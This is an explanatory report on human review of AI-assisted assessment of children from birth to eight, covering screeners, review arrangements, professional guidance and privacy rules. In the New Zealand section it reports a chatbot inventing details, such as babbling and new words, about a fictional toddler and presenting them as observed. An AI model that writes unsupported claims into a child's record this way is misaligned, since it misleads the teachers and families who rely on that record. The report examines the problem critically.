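# Human review of AI-assisted assessment of young children

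## How young children are assessed and where AI enters

Human review of AI-assisted assessment means that a person examines what an AI system takes in, produces or recommends about a child, and has the power to change or reject it. This report covers children from birth to about age eight. Software now scores some of them as they read aloud, drafts accounts of their play, rates their classrooms and helps clinicians diagnose developmental conditions such as autism. The usual safeguard is to have a person check the result. Its value depends on the stage at which the person reviews, who the person is, and whether anyone can tell afterwards that the person actually did the review.

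Adults assessed young children long before this software existed, and the purposes and weaknesses of those older practices carry over to it.

### The main kinds of assessment

The most common kind of assessment is everyday observation. A teacher watches a child at the block table, writes a note, keeps a drawing, and after some weeks sees a pattern. The National Education Goals Panel, a former US federal body, described this as the field's traditional method and judged it effective for tracking development and adapting activities. Some teachers write up their observations as learning stories, which are narratives of what a child did and what it shows about the child's learning. Observation is meant to improve teaching, and a mistake does little harm because the teacher will watch the child again the next day. Quality varies, though. FutureEd's *Tough Test* (2022) attributed weak observational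 measures in childcare and preschool programs partly to a lack of teacher training.

Most public preschool programs in the United States also require more formal assessments. Nearly 1.8 million children attended state-funded preschool in 2024–25, according to *State of Preschool*, the yearly survey by the National Institute for Early Education Research (NIEER). NIEER's *Appendix A* (2026), which compiles state rules, lists required child assessments as "not applicable" for only 7 of 67 public programs. About half of the 67 must assess all seven listed domains, from literacy to motor development. *Too Young to Test* (Heubeck, 2026) describes the assessments done by Darrell Turner, a preschool teacher in Richmond, Virginia. He gives each child a state mathematics assessment one-on-one, fills in a rating scale on self-regulation and social skills, and runs a literacy screener three times a year.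 Administrators sometimes look at the children's progress when they evaluate the teacher.

A screener is a short test meant for all children that identifies those who may need a fuller evaluation, but does not diagnose them. For infants and toddlers it is usually a questionnaire that a parent completes, and the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends one at 9, 18 and 30 months. Yet parents of only 36.5% of US children aged 9 to 35 months reported completing one in the past year, according to the America's Health Rankings analysis of a 2023–24 federal survey, ranging from 20.3% in Nevada to 65.6% in Vermont. The true figure may be higher, since some parents forget the form or never knew what it was for. The Hechinger Report's *In New York, most kids miss recommended screening for autism, speech delays* cites a 2020 study in which nearly two-thirds of pediatricians said they did some screening.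 Child Trends reports that the rate reached 78% in fiscal 2024 under a federal program in which trained visitors bring the questionnaire to the home. A child whom the screener flags should be evaluated, but one it misses usually gets no further attention until somebody worries.

Kindergarten entry assessments record what children can do near the start of school. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in its survey *Kindergarten Readiness* that 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) required districts to give one in 2023–24. Counts are higher under looser definitions. WestEd's *Kindergarten Entry Assessments* (2024) counts 37 states when district-level assessments are included, while another version of the same brief (WestEd, 2024) counts 34. Some of these are direct assessments, in which an adult asks the child to respond to a prompt, and others rely on what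 teachers record during ordinary activities (Learning Policy Institute, *High-Quality Early Childhood Assessment*). States use the results mainly to inform the public and satisfy their legislatures. Teachers told GAO that they use the scores to sort children into learning groups and assign extra help.

Diagnostic evaluation is slower and has greater consequences. Specialists examine one child to find out whether a disability or delay is present, and the result can determine whether the child gets therapy and special education. America's Health Rankings estimates that about 14% of US children have some form of developmental disorder, so the need for evaluation is large. The National Research Council's *Eager to Learn* (2001) warned that norm-referenced tests, which compare a child with a reference group, had often led to misclassification and wrong special education placements. In a survey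 it cited of several hundred psychologists who worked with young children, only 4% supported standardized intelligence tests for children with developmental problems.

The last kind of assessment rates the classroom rather than the individual child. An observer visits a preschool and rates the setting or the way adults talk and respond to children, often with a published instrument such as the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS). The results have consequences for programs. According to NIEER's tables, Arkansas requires its preschools to reach 5.0 on a set of environment rating scales, and programs in California, Florida, Louisiana and Michigan use observation data both in funding decisions and to identify preschools for corrective action or sanctions. Nebraska and North Carolina require their observers to meet a standard of 85% reliability. Many programs can afford such visits only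 occasionally, as FutureEd noted. That is one obvious reason they might use software that can rate a recording.

### Why results are less stable at this age

Young children change quickly and unevenly. A child may say almost nothing for months and then speak in sentences within weeks, while her motor skills stay the same. NWEA's *Making sense of early childhood assessment* quotes the Division for Early Childhood, a professional body, as saying that very young children's scores "tend to be unstable" for this reason. Even a correct score becomes outdated. One kindergarten teacher told GAO that she gave the entry assessment over the first 60 days of school and doubted that the results showed what her pupils could do on arrival.

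A child's performance also depends on who is asking and where. The National Research Council noted that young children have limited control over their attention, that unfamiliar examiners find it hard to build rapport with them, and that an examiner's race, gender or size can affect how well they concentrate. Children may also speak differently when an adult prompts them than when they want something. In ethnographic research that the council drew on, white middle-class American mothers asked their infants questions to which everybody knew the answer ("Where is Teddy Bear?"). Children who grow up with such questions find a test less odd than children who learn by quietly watching adults. NAEYC's *DAP*, the guideline on developmentally appropriate practice from the main US association of early educators, recommends an assessor and a setting that the child already knows.

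This limits what a reviewer can achieve by rescoring, which means listening again to the child's original response and correcting the machine's mark. If a four-year-old was tired and frightened on the morning of the test, the software and the teacher may give her silence the same score, which correctly records that she didn't answer but misrepresents what she can do. The council's first principle for any important decision was that no single procedure should settle it.

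The child cannot contest the result because she doesn't know there is a score, let alone that a question was marked wrong because a door slammed. A parent can object for her, but only if the parent knows what happened. Julia Day, a school psychologist in New York State interviewed by The Hechinger Report, completed every screener at her son's pediatric visits as he fell behind on one milestone after another. In her account, the problem was with the people who handled the forms. The pediatrician never raised a concern, and Day never learned the scores. She sought an evaluation herself, and her son qualified for physical and speech therapy.

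### One child through seven stages

Research on AI with this age group is recent and mostly concerns teaching. *Applications of generative AI in early childhood education* (Zhang, Halili and Zainuddin, 2026) covers 29 empirical studies, published up to July 2025, of systems that generate text, images or other material. The main themes were teachers' use of technology, children's interaction with AI (especially storytelling) and special education. The benefits consistently depended on an adult taking an active part. This gives some support for keeping people involved, but it does not show at which point in an assessment they are needed.

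Leila, a hypothetical five-year-old, speaks Arabic at home and has just started kindergarten in a district that uses a tablet to screen children's reading.

*Choosing the tool* happens before anyone has met the child. An official compares products, perhaps with a chatbot that summarizes the vendors' technical manuals. A reviewer at this stage can check which children the vendor tested the software on, and whether they included five-year-olds whose first language is Arabic. NAEYC's rule is to use an assessment only for the populations and purposes for which evidence supports it. A mistake in choosing the tool affects every child in the district, and someone who later reviews a single score will have trouble noticing it.

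*Capturing evidence* takes six minutes in a corridor, where the tablet plays instructions and records Leila as she names letters and reads words. The software may filter out noise or trim pauses. An adult beside her can see that she whispers, watches another child and doesn't understand what to tap. Someone who reads the results a week later won't know this unless the adult wrote it down. In GAO's study, four of the six teacher groups reported that children struggled with the technology itself, and one described teaching them to use a track pad before testing could begin.

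Software most clearly takes over *scoring*, where it converts the child's speech into likely words and marks each response right or wrong. If Leila reads "three" correctly but the software mishears her accent as "tree", her teacher can catch the error by playing the recording, but can't rescore her answers if the district keeps only the total.

*Interpreting* is deciding what the total means. The software compares Leila's number with a cut-off, labels her "at risk", and may generate a paragraph about weak awareness of sounds. Her teacher can ask whether the low number reflects her reading, unfamiliar English words or a bad morning. That takes knowledge of Leila, which a specialist at the district office might lack despite having better training in tests.

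The next step is *deciding*, when the system might recommend a reading group, extra lessons or a referral for evaluation. A reviewer can weigh the recommendation against classroom work and the family's reports, and consider how easily the school could undo the decision. One GAO group said its school gives children below a benchmark thirty extra minutes of reading a day, which is easy to stop, whereas a disability label is not easy to remove.

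*Telling the family* now often involves a letter that AI can draft and translate. Leila's teacher can notice if the English draft presents a screening flag as a diagnosis, but she can't check the Arabic translation, so it makes sense for someone who reads Arabic to review it.

*Keeping the record* comes last. The system stores the score, and next year's teacher may read an automatic summary of it. If Leila's teacher corrected the total in October, a reviewer can see whether the correction reached her file or whether the original label is still there. An auditor would also want to see the machine's first output, the change, who made it and why.

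### Four forms of review

Schools can attach a person to any of these stages in different ways, and the word "review" covers all of them.

Under *approval before release*, an output has no effect until a person acts on it. When that person is an educator, people call this having an educator in the loop. Leila's label would sit in a queue until her teacher accepted or changed it. Every child's result goes to a person first, but this takes teachers' time, and a hurried teacher may approve the whole queue.

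Under *override on request*, the label takes effect at once, and a person reviews it only if someone objects. This can work for adults who receive a decision and dispute it. For young children, it relies on a parent or teacher who knows that the AI produced a label and has some reason to doubt it.

In *review of flagged cases only*, a person checks the results that the software flags, either because they suggest a problem or because the score is uncertain. This takes less reviewer time than checking every result and focuses attention on results likely to lead to action, but the reviewer sees only what the software selects.

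In *later sampling*, someone checks a random set of past results against the original evidence. The check comes too late for most of the children concerned, but of the four forms of review, only this one is designed to show how often the system is wrong, including among results that nobody questioned.

### A screening example

A numerical example shows the difference between these forms. Suppose the screener is used on 1,000 children, of whom 100 have a reading difficulty that a full evaluation would confirm. Its *sensitivity* is 80%, so it flags 80% of the children who have the difficulty. Its *specificity* is also 80%, so it passes 80% of those who don't.

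| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No reading difficulty | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The screener therefore flags 260 children, of whom 80 have the difficulty and 180 are false positives. The share of flagged children who have the difficulty is the *positive predictive value*, here 80 out of 260, or about 31%. This surprises people who hear "80% accurate" and expect four in five flags to be right. The value is low because children without the difficulty are nine times as numerous, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false positives than there are true cases. If only 50 of the 1,000 children had the difficulty, the same screener's positive predictive value would drop to 40 out of 230, or about 17%.

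The 20 children in the "passed" column are false negatives. If the school reviews only flagged cases, even a perfect reviewer, who clears all 180 false positives and keeps all 80 true ones, would never see these 20. A more realistic reviewer would miss slightly more children with difficulties. If she rightly clears 90% of the false positives but wrongly clears 10% of the true ones, 90 flags remain, of which 72 are correct. The predictive value rises from 31% to 80%, but the number of missed children also rises, from 20 to 28. Reviewing only flagged cases can remove children from the list but not add them, so it can never raise sensitivity.

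With approval before release, someone would see all 1,000 results, but they would find the 20 missed children only if they checked each child's actual responses despite a "pass", or knew the child well enough to doubt it. Override on request helps when a parent doubts a pass. Sampling would find a few of the 20. A random tenth of the 740 children who passed is 74 children, and on average it would include 2 of the 20. About one time in eight it would include none, and the district could wrongly conclude that its screener misses nobody.

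## The arguments for and against review at every stage

An obvious remedy for the problem in the screening example is full review, in which a person approves everything before release at all seven stages and for every child, including those who pass. This is the most demanding arrangement a school could adopt, and the professional bodies with a position on AI or on early assessment mostly ask for something narrower.

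### What professional bodies require and what they recommend

The National Education Association (NEA), a US union of educators with 3 million members, says in its policy on AI, *VII. Full Statement Text*, that nobody should make high-stakes or determinative decisions on AI-informed data alone. Its examples include student assessment, placement and "diagnoses of any kind". A school may weigh AI data among several other factors, but these decisions "must rely primarily on the professional expertise and judgment of humans".

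What NEA's position requires depends largely on how "alone" and "primarily" are read. A teacher who reads an AI score, adds a line from her own notes and signs a referral has not relied on the score alone. It is harder to say whether she has relied primarily on her own judgment, and NEA gives no test for that.

NEA also wants educators to help choose AI tools and to reassess them regularly, and it suggests review boards or scheduled audits. People would therefore be involved in choosing the tool, making the decision and checking the tool later, but NEA does not ask anyone to rescore each child's answers. According to NEA (2024), the union's board sent the statement to its Representative Assembly for final action in July 2024. The statement guides what the union campaigns for, but districts can ignore it unless a contract or law requires them to follow it.

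NAEYC states its strictest requirements as duties of the individual educator. Its earlier code of ethics required educators to "strive to ensure" that decisions on enrollment, retention or special education were never based on a single assessment. *Code of Ethics for Early Childhood Educators* (2024), a draft revision NAEYC circulated for comment, prohibits basing these decisions on a single assessment. The draft also limits AI to uses that are intentional, responsible and developmentally appropriate, and requires educators to involve family members and staff who have relevant knowledge in decisions about a child. NAEYC's board adopted the revised code in July 2025, according to its Chinese edition, *幼教從業人員道德準則* (2025).

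According to NAEYC, educators commit to its *Code of Ethics for Early Childhood Educators* voluntarily, and the code covers only matters over which they have authority. Yet NAEYC concedes in its guideline on practice that individual educators often do not control decisions about assessment. A teacher may therefore have a duty not to rely on a single score while her district uses that score to assign children to groups. NAEYC asks teachers in that position to object, push for a better measure and limit the damage in their own classrooms.

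The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Observational Formative Assessment in Early Childhood* also includes the single-assessment principle, with particular emphasis on diagnosis and labeling. The principle is sensible, but it does not amount to human review. A district could satisfy it by combining two automated scores without anybody looking at either.

Zero to Three, a US nonprofit concerned with infants and toddlers, offers advice but sets no rule on review. Its *AI and Early Childhood Development* recommends AI that saves adults time and warns against AI that takes over their role. Its *Generation AI* proposes judging a technology by whether it helps caregivers and educators to be more present with children or substitutes for their presence.

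Researchers in early childhood education give similar advice. Chen Ruyi, who heads preschool education degree programmes at the Singapore University of Social Sciences, says in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI进入学前教育 教师专业判断仍是关键* that AI can help teachers observe and assess children, provided they apply professional judgment to its output. Alston (2025), in *AI in early learning*, reports on an editorial in which Jennifer Chen and Hui Li warn of biased algorithms, privacy breaches and diminished agency for children aged three to eight. They want policymakers, developers, educators and families to share responsibility. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which of the four should have listened to the recording.

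Since 1 September 2025, Australia has required early childhood services to have policies and procedures on the safe use of digital technology, including AI, according to The Sector's *Using AI responsibly and ethically in ECEC*. Whether anyone reviews a particular child's result depends on the service's policy.

### Five arguments for full review

None of these documents calls for human review at every stage, but they provide premises for five arguments in its favor. Some of these arguments apply to more stages than others.

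Each stage of an assessment works from what the previous stage produced, so early errors carry forward. Someone who reviews a late stage usually sees the earlier results without the evidence behind them. If both points are true, every stage needs a reviewer to catch errors where they arise. NEA accepts part of this argument when it asks schools to vet tools before using them and to monitor them afterwards, because it considers the underlying data and programming biased, incomplete and soon out of date.

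Suppose, for illustration, that capturing, scoring, interpreting and deciding each go wrong independently for 5 children in 100. About 19 children in 100 would then have at least one error in their assessment. A perfect reviewer who sees only the interpretation and the decision would still leave about 10 with errors in capturing or scoring. If she also has the recording, she can correct the scoring, which leaves 5. A school can therefore address much of this argument by giving the evidence to one late reviewer. That won't work for things in the corridor that nobody noted, or for a badly chosen tool.

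Another argument rests on what the educator knows. The right reading of a result depends on facts about the child that the software lacks and the educator may have. An educator should therefore review the result. Peetz Stephens (2026), in *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing*, quotes Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, who says that because AI lacks this contextual information, "leaving the AI to make all the decisions is not a good policy". Lee's conclusion is about decisions, and the premise doesn't stretch much further. It supports review when someone interprets a score or acts on it. It gives little help with choosing among products, or with scoring, where a stranger with a good ear can usually tell whether Leila said "three". (Lee and his fellow panelists did want people to check AI's scores for errors, but that is a worry about accuracy more than context.)

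The premise that the teacher knows the child is also weakest early in the school year, when schools do much of their assessing. When Minnesota announced an observation-based kindergarten assessment, one commenter quoted by Heubeck asked for a few weeks to get to know the children first. A teacher who does know a child may already have a fixed opinion of her, which is one reason NAEYC wants assessors to work against their own bias through training, reflection and regular reviews of the data.

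A third argument for review is that young children can't object to an assessment, so an adult has to check it without waiting for a complaint. Delaney and Chen say in *Developmental Considerations and Practical Recommendations for Parents and Early Childhood Educators* that adults cannot expect children from birth to eight to understand how AI tools work, and that children are not fully able to until early adolescence. They were writing about children who use AI, but the point also applies to children whom AI assesses.

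Override on request cannot be the only safeguard for a child who has no say. This does not require seven separate checks, since one check before the decision would already protect the child. Capture is an exception, because a four-year-old who turns away from the tablet or stops talking may be objecting in the only way she can, and somebody has to be in the room to notice.

Fourth, parents are owed an explanation from a person who can answer for the result and change it. Software can print reasons but can't answer for them, and neither can a teacher who merely forwards the printout. So a person must review the result before the family hears it. NAEYC's draft code supports the duty to explain, since it requires educators to interpret results fairly, acknowledge the limits of the instrument and make the results accessible to families. For hard cases, NAEYC's *Theoretical Grounding for the "Code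 of Ethics for Early Childhood Educators"* (2025) suggests that educators ask whether they could justify the decision to their community if a reporter asked, which Leila's teacher could hardly do by citing a cut-off.

This argument supports review when a decision is made and when the family is told. For the earlier stages, it supports keeping a record, which takes less work than review and which the teacher can consult when a parent asks what happened. It also seems unfair to make the teacher answer for a tool that an official picked, when the official should answer for that choice.

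The fifth argument would hold even if the software never made a mistake. NAEYC treats assessment as part of teaching, because educators use what they notice to decide what to do next, sometimes in the middle of an interaction. A teacher who receives a correct summary knows the result but hasn't seen how the child got there, so she should take part throughout. NAEYC's *Inspiring Teacher Agency* (2026) adds that assessment can feel disconnected or even burdensome when people treat it as separate from instruction. Lee notes that giving a student feedback is also a way of saying "I paid attention to what you said".

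A teacher can honestly write "I noticed" only about a child she has watched, and reading an AI-drafted account of block play is not the same as watching it. Strictly speaking, then, the fifth argument is a reason for the teacher to observe and interpret for herself, perhaps with software to type up her notes, rather than to review an AI's draft or rescore forty letter names.

Only the argument from early errors, then, supports review at all seven stages. The arguments from context, from the child's inability to object and from answerability mainly support review around the decision and having an adult present at capture.

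### What full review costs

The most practical objection to review at every stage is the time it takes. McCormick Institute's *Streamlining Systems, Stronger Leaders, More Time for Children* recommends that early childhood leaders use AI to write observation summaries and draft preparations for family conferences because it can give them more time. If a teacher must then check everything the AI produces against the evidence at every stage, she may redo most of the old work, and the school pays for the software as well. She will probably also check less carefully as the amount to review grows.

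Reported figures on early assessment offer a rough test of this. Darrell Turner, the Virginia preschool teacher, has about 15 pupils and spends nearly all of the first month of school assessing them one-on-one in a separate room, while two colleagues stay with the class. A month has about 20 school days, so his must include several sittings per child or a good deal of other work. Heubeck doesn't give the total in hours. Kindergarten teachers in all six of GAO's discussion groups said that individual testing so early made it harder for children to settle in. Observation also takes time. Minnesota's new assessment has 16 items, so a teacher with 20 pupils would record 320 ratings.

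Suppose that reviewing one reading screen takes ten minutes: six to listen to a recording like Leila's, and four to consider the interpretation, decide and write down a reason. Reviewing a class of 15 would take two and a half hours, or seven and a half hours a year if the screener runs three times. That is little time compared with most of a month, but the software saves that month only if it can give the test without the teacher. If she sits beside each child, she could mark many of the answers during the test, and the review adds to her work. The software frees the most time when no teacher watches the child take the test, but then no later reviewer can recover what she would have seen.

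The same ten minutes can be applied to the 1,000 children in the screening example, of whom the software wrongly passed 20.

| Results reviewed | Children | Reviewer hours | Wrongly passed children whom the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 167 | 20 |
| Flagged only | 260 | 43 | 0 |
| Flagged, plus a random tenth of passes | 334 | 56 | 2 on average |

Full review takes about 111 hours more than the mixed arrangement, and a person sees 18 more of the missed children. Roughly six hours per child doesn't seem excessive when the child might otherwise go without help. If the reviewer recognizes the difficulty in only one of every three, the figure rises to more than eighteen hours for each child recognized. The workload objection is therefore weaker than it first looks for a screener with serious consequences, but quite strong for routine notes about play, where missing a detail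 does little harm.

### When review hides a weak tool

Another objection is that review can make a weak tool look safe. A district may buy software with thin evidence behind it because a teacher will check the results, and the checked results then look respectable. In the screening example, a realistic reviewer raised the share of correct flags from 31% to 80%, but the number of missed children also rose from 20 to 28. A district that publishes only the 80% is reporting the combined performance of the teacher and the software, and is leaving out the increase in missed children. If the teacher also tends to accept the software's suggestions (automation bias), review offers even less protection.

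The best answer to this comes when a school chooses its tool. NEA wants schools to adopt AI only if independent research, or industry research that meets the same standards, shows that it works for its likely users. Without such evidence, a school may run a trial while it collects some, provided it agrees to stop if the results are disappointing. Under that rule, a school can't use a promise of careful human review as a substitute for evidence that the software works.

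### Review in proportion to the stakes

Even a district with a good tool has limited reviewer hours, and time spent confirming that a child knows the letter M can't be spent on a disability referral. On this view, review should be light where a mistake is harmless and would soon be noticed, and thorough where it could change a child's schooling. NEA and NAEYC both separate decisions by their stakes. NEA has a category of high-stakes decisions, and NAEYC gives special treatment to decisions with "a major impact on children."

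The stakes of an assessment can change after the review. Turner uses his baseline results to plan small groups, a very low-stakes use, but he also says that scores showing little progress can affect an educator's evaluation. A reading score that nobody checked in October because it was used only to group children may be used in a referral meeting in March. A school could set the level of review according to the most serious use it permits for the record, or require a fresh review before any new use.

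Stakes also depend on how many children an error affects. By that measure, choosing the tool is among the highest-stakes decisions in the process, even though it isn't about any particular child.

### Refusing some uses outright

Some critics think certain uses should not go ahead even with a reviewer. In April 2026 the US children's advocacy group Fairplay called for a five-year pause on generative AI products for students from preschool to grade 12. According to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026), 120 organizations and 142 experts signed the position statement. In it, Fairplay (2026) objects that there is no regulatory strategy to protect children from experimentation by education technology companies, and that the industry markets these products to schools although, by the companies' own terms, they are unsuitable for children.

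The argument for refusing to use a system is strongest when using it is itself harmful. A reviewer can correct a wrong score, but she cannot undo a recording that the company should never have made, or return the half hour a child spent with a tablet instead of in conversation. NEA similarly says that schools should not employ tools that undermine the connection between students and educators. Zero to Three says that young children should not be tracked or profiled, but it also approves of AI for "data tracking" in early education settings. The difference isn't obvious when the data are a child's own assessment history.

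The signatories are not the only ones who are uneasy. In a 2024 EdWeek Research Center survey cited by Peetz Stephens, about 36% of teachers, school leaders and district leaders expected AI to make standardized testing worse within five years, while about 19% thought testing might improve. The survey was not specifically about young children.

Refusing to use AI also has drawbacks. Most US parents of young children report no recent developmental screening, and a blanket ban could block a tool that reached some of those families. Fairplay's proposal is narrower. It covers generative products for students, so it would not obviously stop a speech recognition program from scoring a child's reading, or a teacher from using a chatbot to draft her notes. Whoever chooses the tool decides whether to allow those uses, and a district that reviews only scores and referrals misses the stage when it could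 most easily reject the tool.

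## An AI-written learning story in New Zealand

Teachers can use a free chatbot without anyone's approval, unlike a scoring program, which a district can reject before it reaches any child. Gunn, Gaches and Pfieffer (2026), in *Generative AI and narrative assessment practice in early childhood education*, report that some early childhood teachers in New Zealand already use chatbots to write learning stories, though they acknowledge that their firsthand evidence is mostly anecdotal. They asked a chatbot for a learning story to see what it would produce.

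### What a learning story is for

Learning stories grew out of 1990s research on how to assess children under Te Whāriki, New Zealand's early childhood curriculum. Gunn and colleagues describe the curriculum as giving particular weight to *learning dispositions*, which are ways of approaching learning such as confidently expressing a point of view, and to *working theories*, the ideas children form about how the world works. It also aims to build a child's *mana*, a Māori word for something like standing or authority.

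The story is a formative assessment, meant to help the child go on learning, and the child is its main reader. A teacher normally begins with something she noticed, works out what learning it shows, and describes how she and others responded or will respond. She includes the people, places and things that played a part, because Te Whāriki treats learning as something that happens among people. She also draws on the hopes of the child's *whānau* (family) when planning what comes next. Gunn and colleagues argue that, over the years, these stories become part of how children understand themselves.

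Suppose a teacher sees a 16-month-old in the sandpit shout at an older boy until he gives back her bucket. The teacher could record that the child is making louder and more varied sounds. Under Te Whāriki, the teacher would more likely write to the child, "You told Tama you wanted the bucket, and he listened. We will make sure the others listen to you too." Both accounts fit what the teacher heard, but they lead to different plans for the next week.

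### The story about Casey

Gunn and colleagues wanted to know what a teacher would get from ChatGPT with very little effort. They invented a child called Casey and asked the free version to "help me write a learning story about Casey". Afterwards they realized that "about" should have been "for", since a learning story is for the child. They tried again with "for" and a different child, and the output had the same features.

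ChatGPT first offered a structure that included headings for "learning and development" and "reflection", which the authors did not recognize as parts of a learning story. As evidence, they then told it that Casey was 16 months old and that the writer had noticed Casey using their voice in different ways over the last eight months.

From this the program produced a story about Casey's "vocal exploration". In the story, Casey babbled, tried new words, expressed excitement, repeated sounds and enjoyed other people's responses, and Casey's abilities had "evolved significantly". None of these details came from the prompts. They are sensible guesses about a 16-month-old, which makes them harder to catch. A teacher who knew a real Casey might accept the detail about babbling, and it might even be true, although nobody had reported it.

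The text also used "voice" more narrowly than the authors did. They meant a child's growing ability to express views and feelings and to take part in the life of the group. The program described speech sounds as a step toward talking and compared Casey with a typical path of development. It wrote about Casey in the third person and mentioned no teacher or particular place. The authors judged the result closer to a diagnosis than to feedback for a learner.

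When they asked for an interpretation in relation to Te Whāriki, the program added links to the curriculum, including some of its Māori terms. It used the curriculum's goals to explain, in the past tense, how Casey had developed. The authors call this a fundamental misuse, because the goals are meant to guide teachers in designing places to learn. This may be the most difficult part of the output for a reviewer, because the correct vocabulary makes the text look as if someone who knows the curriculum wrote it. When they lastly asked for planning ideas, the program listed activities but included nothing about Casey's dispositions or working theories.

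The authors doubt that such a tool saves teachers much time, because teachers would probably have to work to get a recognizable story out of it. They decline to call the output a learning story. They want teachers and student teachers to discuss the practice before it undermines the curriculum, but they do not propose a ban.

The exercise was informal, as the authors say. Casey was an invented child, so there was no real event to check the text against. The authors judged the output themselves and did not compare it with stories by teachers. They also admit that they gave the program no information about other people or places, which helps explain why the story lacked them. A teacher who pasted in half a page of notes and asked for a letter to the child would probably get a better story.

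The invented details are stronger evidence. The prompt gave the program few facts, but the program could have left gaps or asked questions before writing the story. It asked whether the authors wanted to add anything only afterwards. One conversation about a fictional child can show that this happens, but not how often.

### Why editing a draft is different

A teacher who writes from observation has to decide which moment of the morning mattered, what it showed and who else was involved. If she edits an AI draft instead, the text already contains answers to those questions. She can change the answers, but she has to notice them first, and a fluent draft gives her little reason to question them.

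Someone who did not see an event needs a record of it to verify the account. If the manager of Casey's center reads the story before it goes to the family, she can correct the grammar, question anything that sounds odd for a 16-month-old, and see whether the story addresses the child. But she can't tell whether Casey tried a new word on Tuesday unless somebody wrote it down or filmed it. The teacher who was in the room is better able to check, but perhaps only slightly after three weeks of working with twenty other children.

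Omissions are even harder to correct, because only someone who remembers the older boy and the bucket can put them back in the story. A careful editor can delete an unsupported sentence without remembering the event.

A draft may also settle the interpretation before the teacher has formed her own. If she first reads that the child in the sandpit was exploring sounds, she may correct the details and never ask whether the story was about being heard. This resembles automation bias, but Gunn and colleagues did not test whether teachers behave this way, and no teacher in their exercise edited anything. They cite research suggesting that uncritical use of AI may erode critical thinking, but that research is not about learning stories.

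The closest evidence comes from older software. *Understanding how early childhood educators see learning through digitally cast eyes* (2021) examines the digital documentation platforms on which educators record and share children's learning. The researchers interviewed six educators at four sites in Australia and New Zealand, using video to prompt their recall. They proposed that the platforms shape which learning educators see, partly because some learning is easier to tag and track. Six interviews can suggest this effect but not measure it, and the study predates the chatbots that now draft whole stories.

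There is also a good argument for using AI to help write learning stories. Purdue, Hohaia-Rollinson and colleagues (2025), in *The benefits and challenges of using AI in learning and teaching*, see generative AI as a support for student teachers and teachers with learning disabilities. A teacher with dyslexia may notice a great deal in the sandpit but find it exhausting to write up. If she dictates what she saw and what she thinks it meant, and a program turns this into clean sentences, the interpretation is still hers and she can check each line against her own account. The danger is much greater when the program writes the story before the teacher has given her own account.

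### Teachers who had to validate the reports

An Indonesian project, described by Hayati, Wari and Wahyuni (2026) in *Development of an AI-Assisted Authentic Assessment Model*, also started from teachers' notes. It involved ten teachers and five principals at five early childhood institutions in Bantul, in the Yogyakarta region. Before the project, teachers observed children during activities but tended to write up their records only when report cards were due, and they often described quite different children in similar terms. Teachers' unaided accounts can therefore be flat too, so comparisons between AI drafts and human writing should use what teachers actually produce.

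Hayati and colleagues designed templates for children's work, observation checklists and anecdotal notes, and a rubric based on the national curriculum. The anecdote template has one column for the event and another for the teacher's analysis, so a teacher who fills it in records an interpretation before seeing any AI text. After identifying information was removed, teachers uploaded the records to NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from documents the user supplies. NotebookLM generated a narrative report on each child, with suggestions for activities at school and at home. Teachers had to review and verify every report, and revise it if necessary, before it entered the child's developmental record.

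Here the teachers approve reports before release, and they have notes to check the drafts against, which a reader of the Casey story would lack. Hayati and colleagues do not report how many reports the teachers changed, what they corrected or how long it took. They describe AI-assisted analysis as faster than manual work but give no times.

The study's main number is a score of 4.4 out of 5 from two experts. Both gave 5 for content and presentation, 4 for language and design, and 3 for *construct validity*, which is whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to. Those five scores average 4.2, so the published figure appears to be a mistake. More importantly, the experts rated the templates, and a well-designed template can still lead to a false report if the program adds a detail that nobody wrote on it. To measure accuracy, someone would have to compare a sample of reports with the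 notes, sentence by sentence, and count the unsupported claims before and after the teachers' edits. The drop in unsupported claims would show how much the teachers' review achieved.

Research elsewhere does not fill this gap. The scoping review *Digital technologies for early childhood assessment and evaluation* (Bittner, Highfield and Thompson, 2026) maps existing research on educators' experiences with digital assessment tools. Bittner and colleagues infer from this research that generative AI will probably bring the same benefits and difficulties as older tools, including questions about documentation and about children's voice in their own assessment. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how teachers review AI drafts, and they report a "stark lack of research" on early childhood educators' use of generative AI.

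They also point out that many documentation platforms now include generative features. Nuttall, Rooney and colleagues (2023) report in *The impact of digital documentation platforms on early childhood educators’ work* that thousands of centers worldwide use such platforms. A service might therefore get a drafting tool through a software update without anyone having chosen one.

### Official guidance

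New Zealand's Ministry of Education tells staff in *Generative AI* to check AI output because it can be plausible but wrong. The Ministry also warns that the models are likely to be weak on *mātauranga* (Māori knowledge) and the Māori language, which matters for a curriculum with Māori concepts at its center. The guidance is for schools and does not mention learning stories. Cunningham (2025) reports in *Educators concerned as Govt u-turns on AI* that the Ministry now accepts AI help with some marking under human oversight, and that principals complained this left too much up to them.

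One of the Ministry's rules is never to send any AI tool the personal information of anyone under 13. If early childhood teachers followed it, it would affect every child in their service. Changing a child's name may not be enough, because the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy guidance for the education sector* (2026), which does cover early childhood services, counts information as personal if it is enough to identify the child. A note about the only twin in the center who wears a hearing aid identifies her without a name. The details that would make a draft accurate are often the ones that identify the child, so a teacher who removes them may end up with a prompt that has about as little detail as Casey's.

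Privacy law also applies to the finished story. According to *Accuracy of information* (2026), from the Commissioner's office, education providers must take reasonable steps to check that information about a child is accurate, complete and not misleading before they use or share it. That duty would seem to cover a story with invented babbling that is sent to a family. The office's *AI and the Information Privacy Principles* calls for human review before anyone acts on an AI output, and for telling people how, when and why an organization uses the tool. For platforms that gain AI through an update, the office's *Digital technologies* advises reviewing a product again when the vendor adds functions.

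*Generative AI-Supported reflective practice in early childhood education and care* (Thompson, 2026) reviewed research and policy published between 2018 and 2025 and found that Australian early childhood services often lacked the governance of generative AI that some school systems had. Australia now requires each service to have a digital technology policy, but this would improve governance only if the policy named who checks an AI-drafted story and what they check it against.

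### What a reviewer should check

The best reviewer is usually the teacher who saw the event. She should begin with her source notes, which can be just a photograph or a few dated lines. If she has no notes and can't remember the event well, she has nothing to check the draft against and should leave the story unwritten or wait for another occasion.

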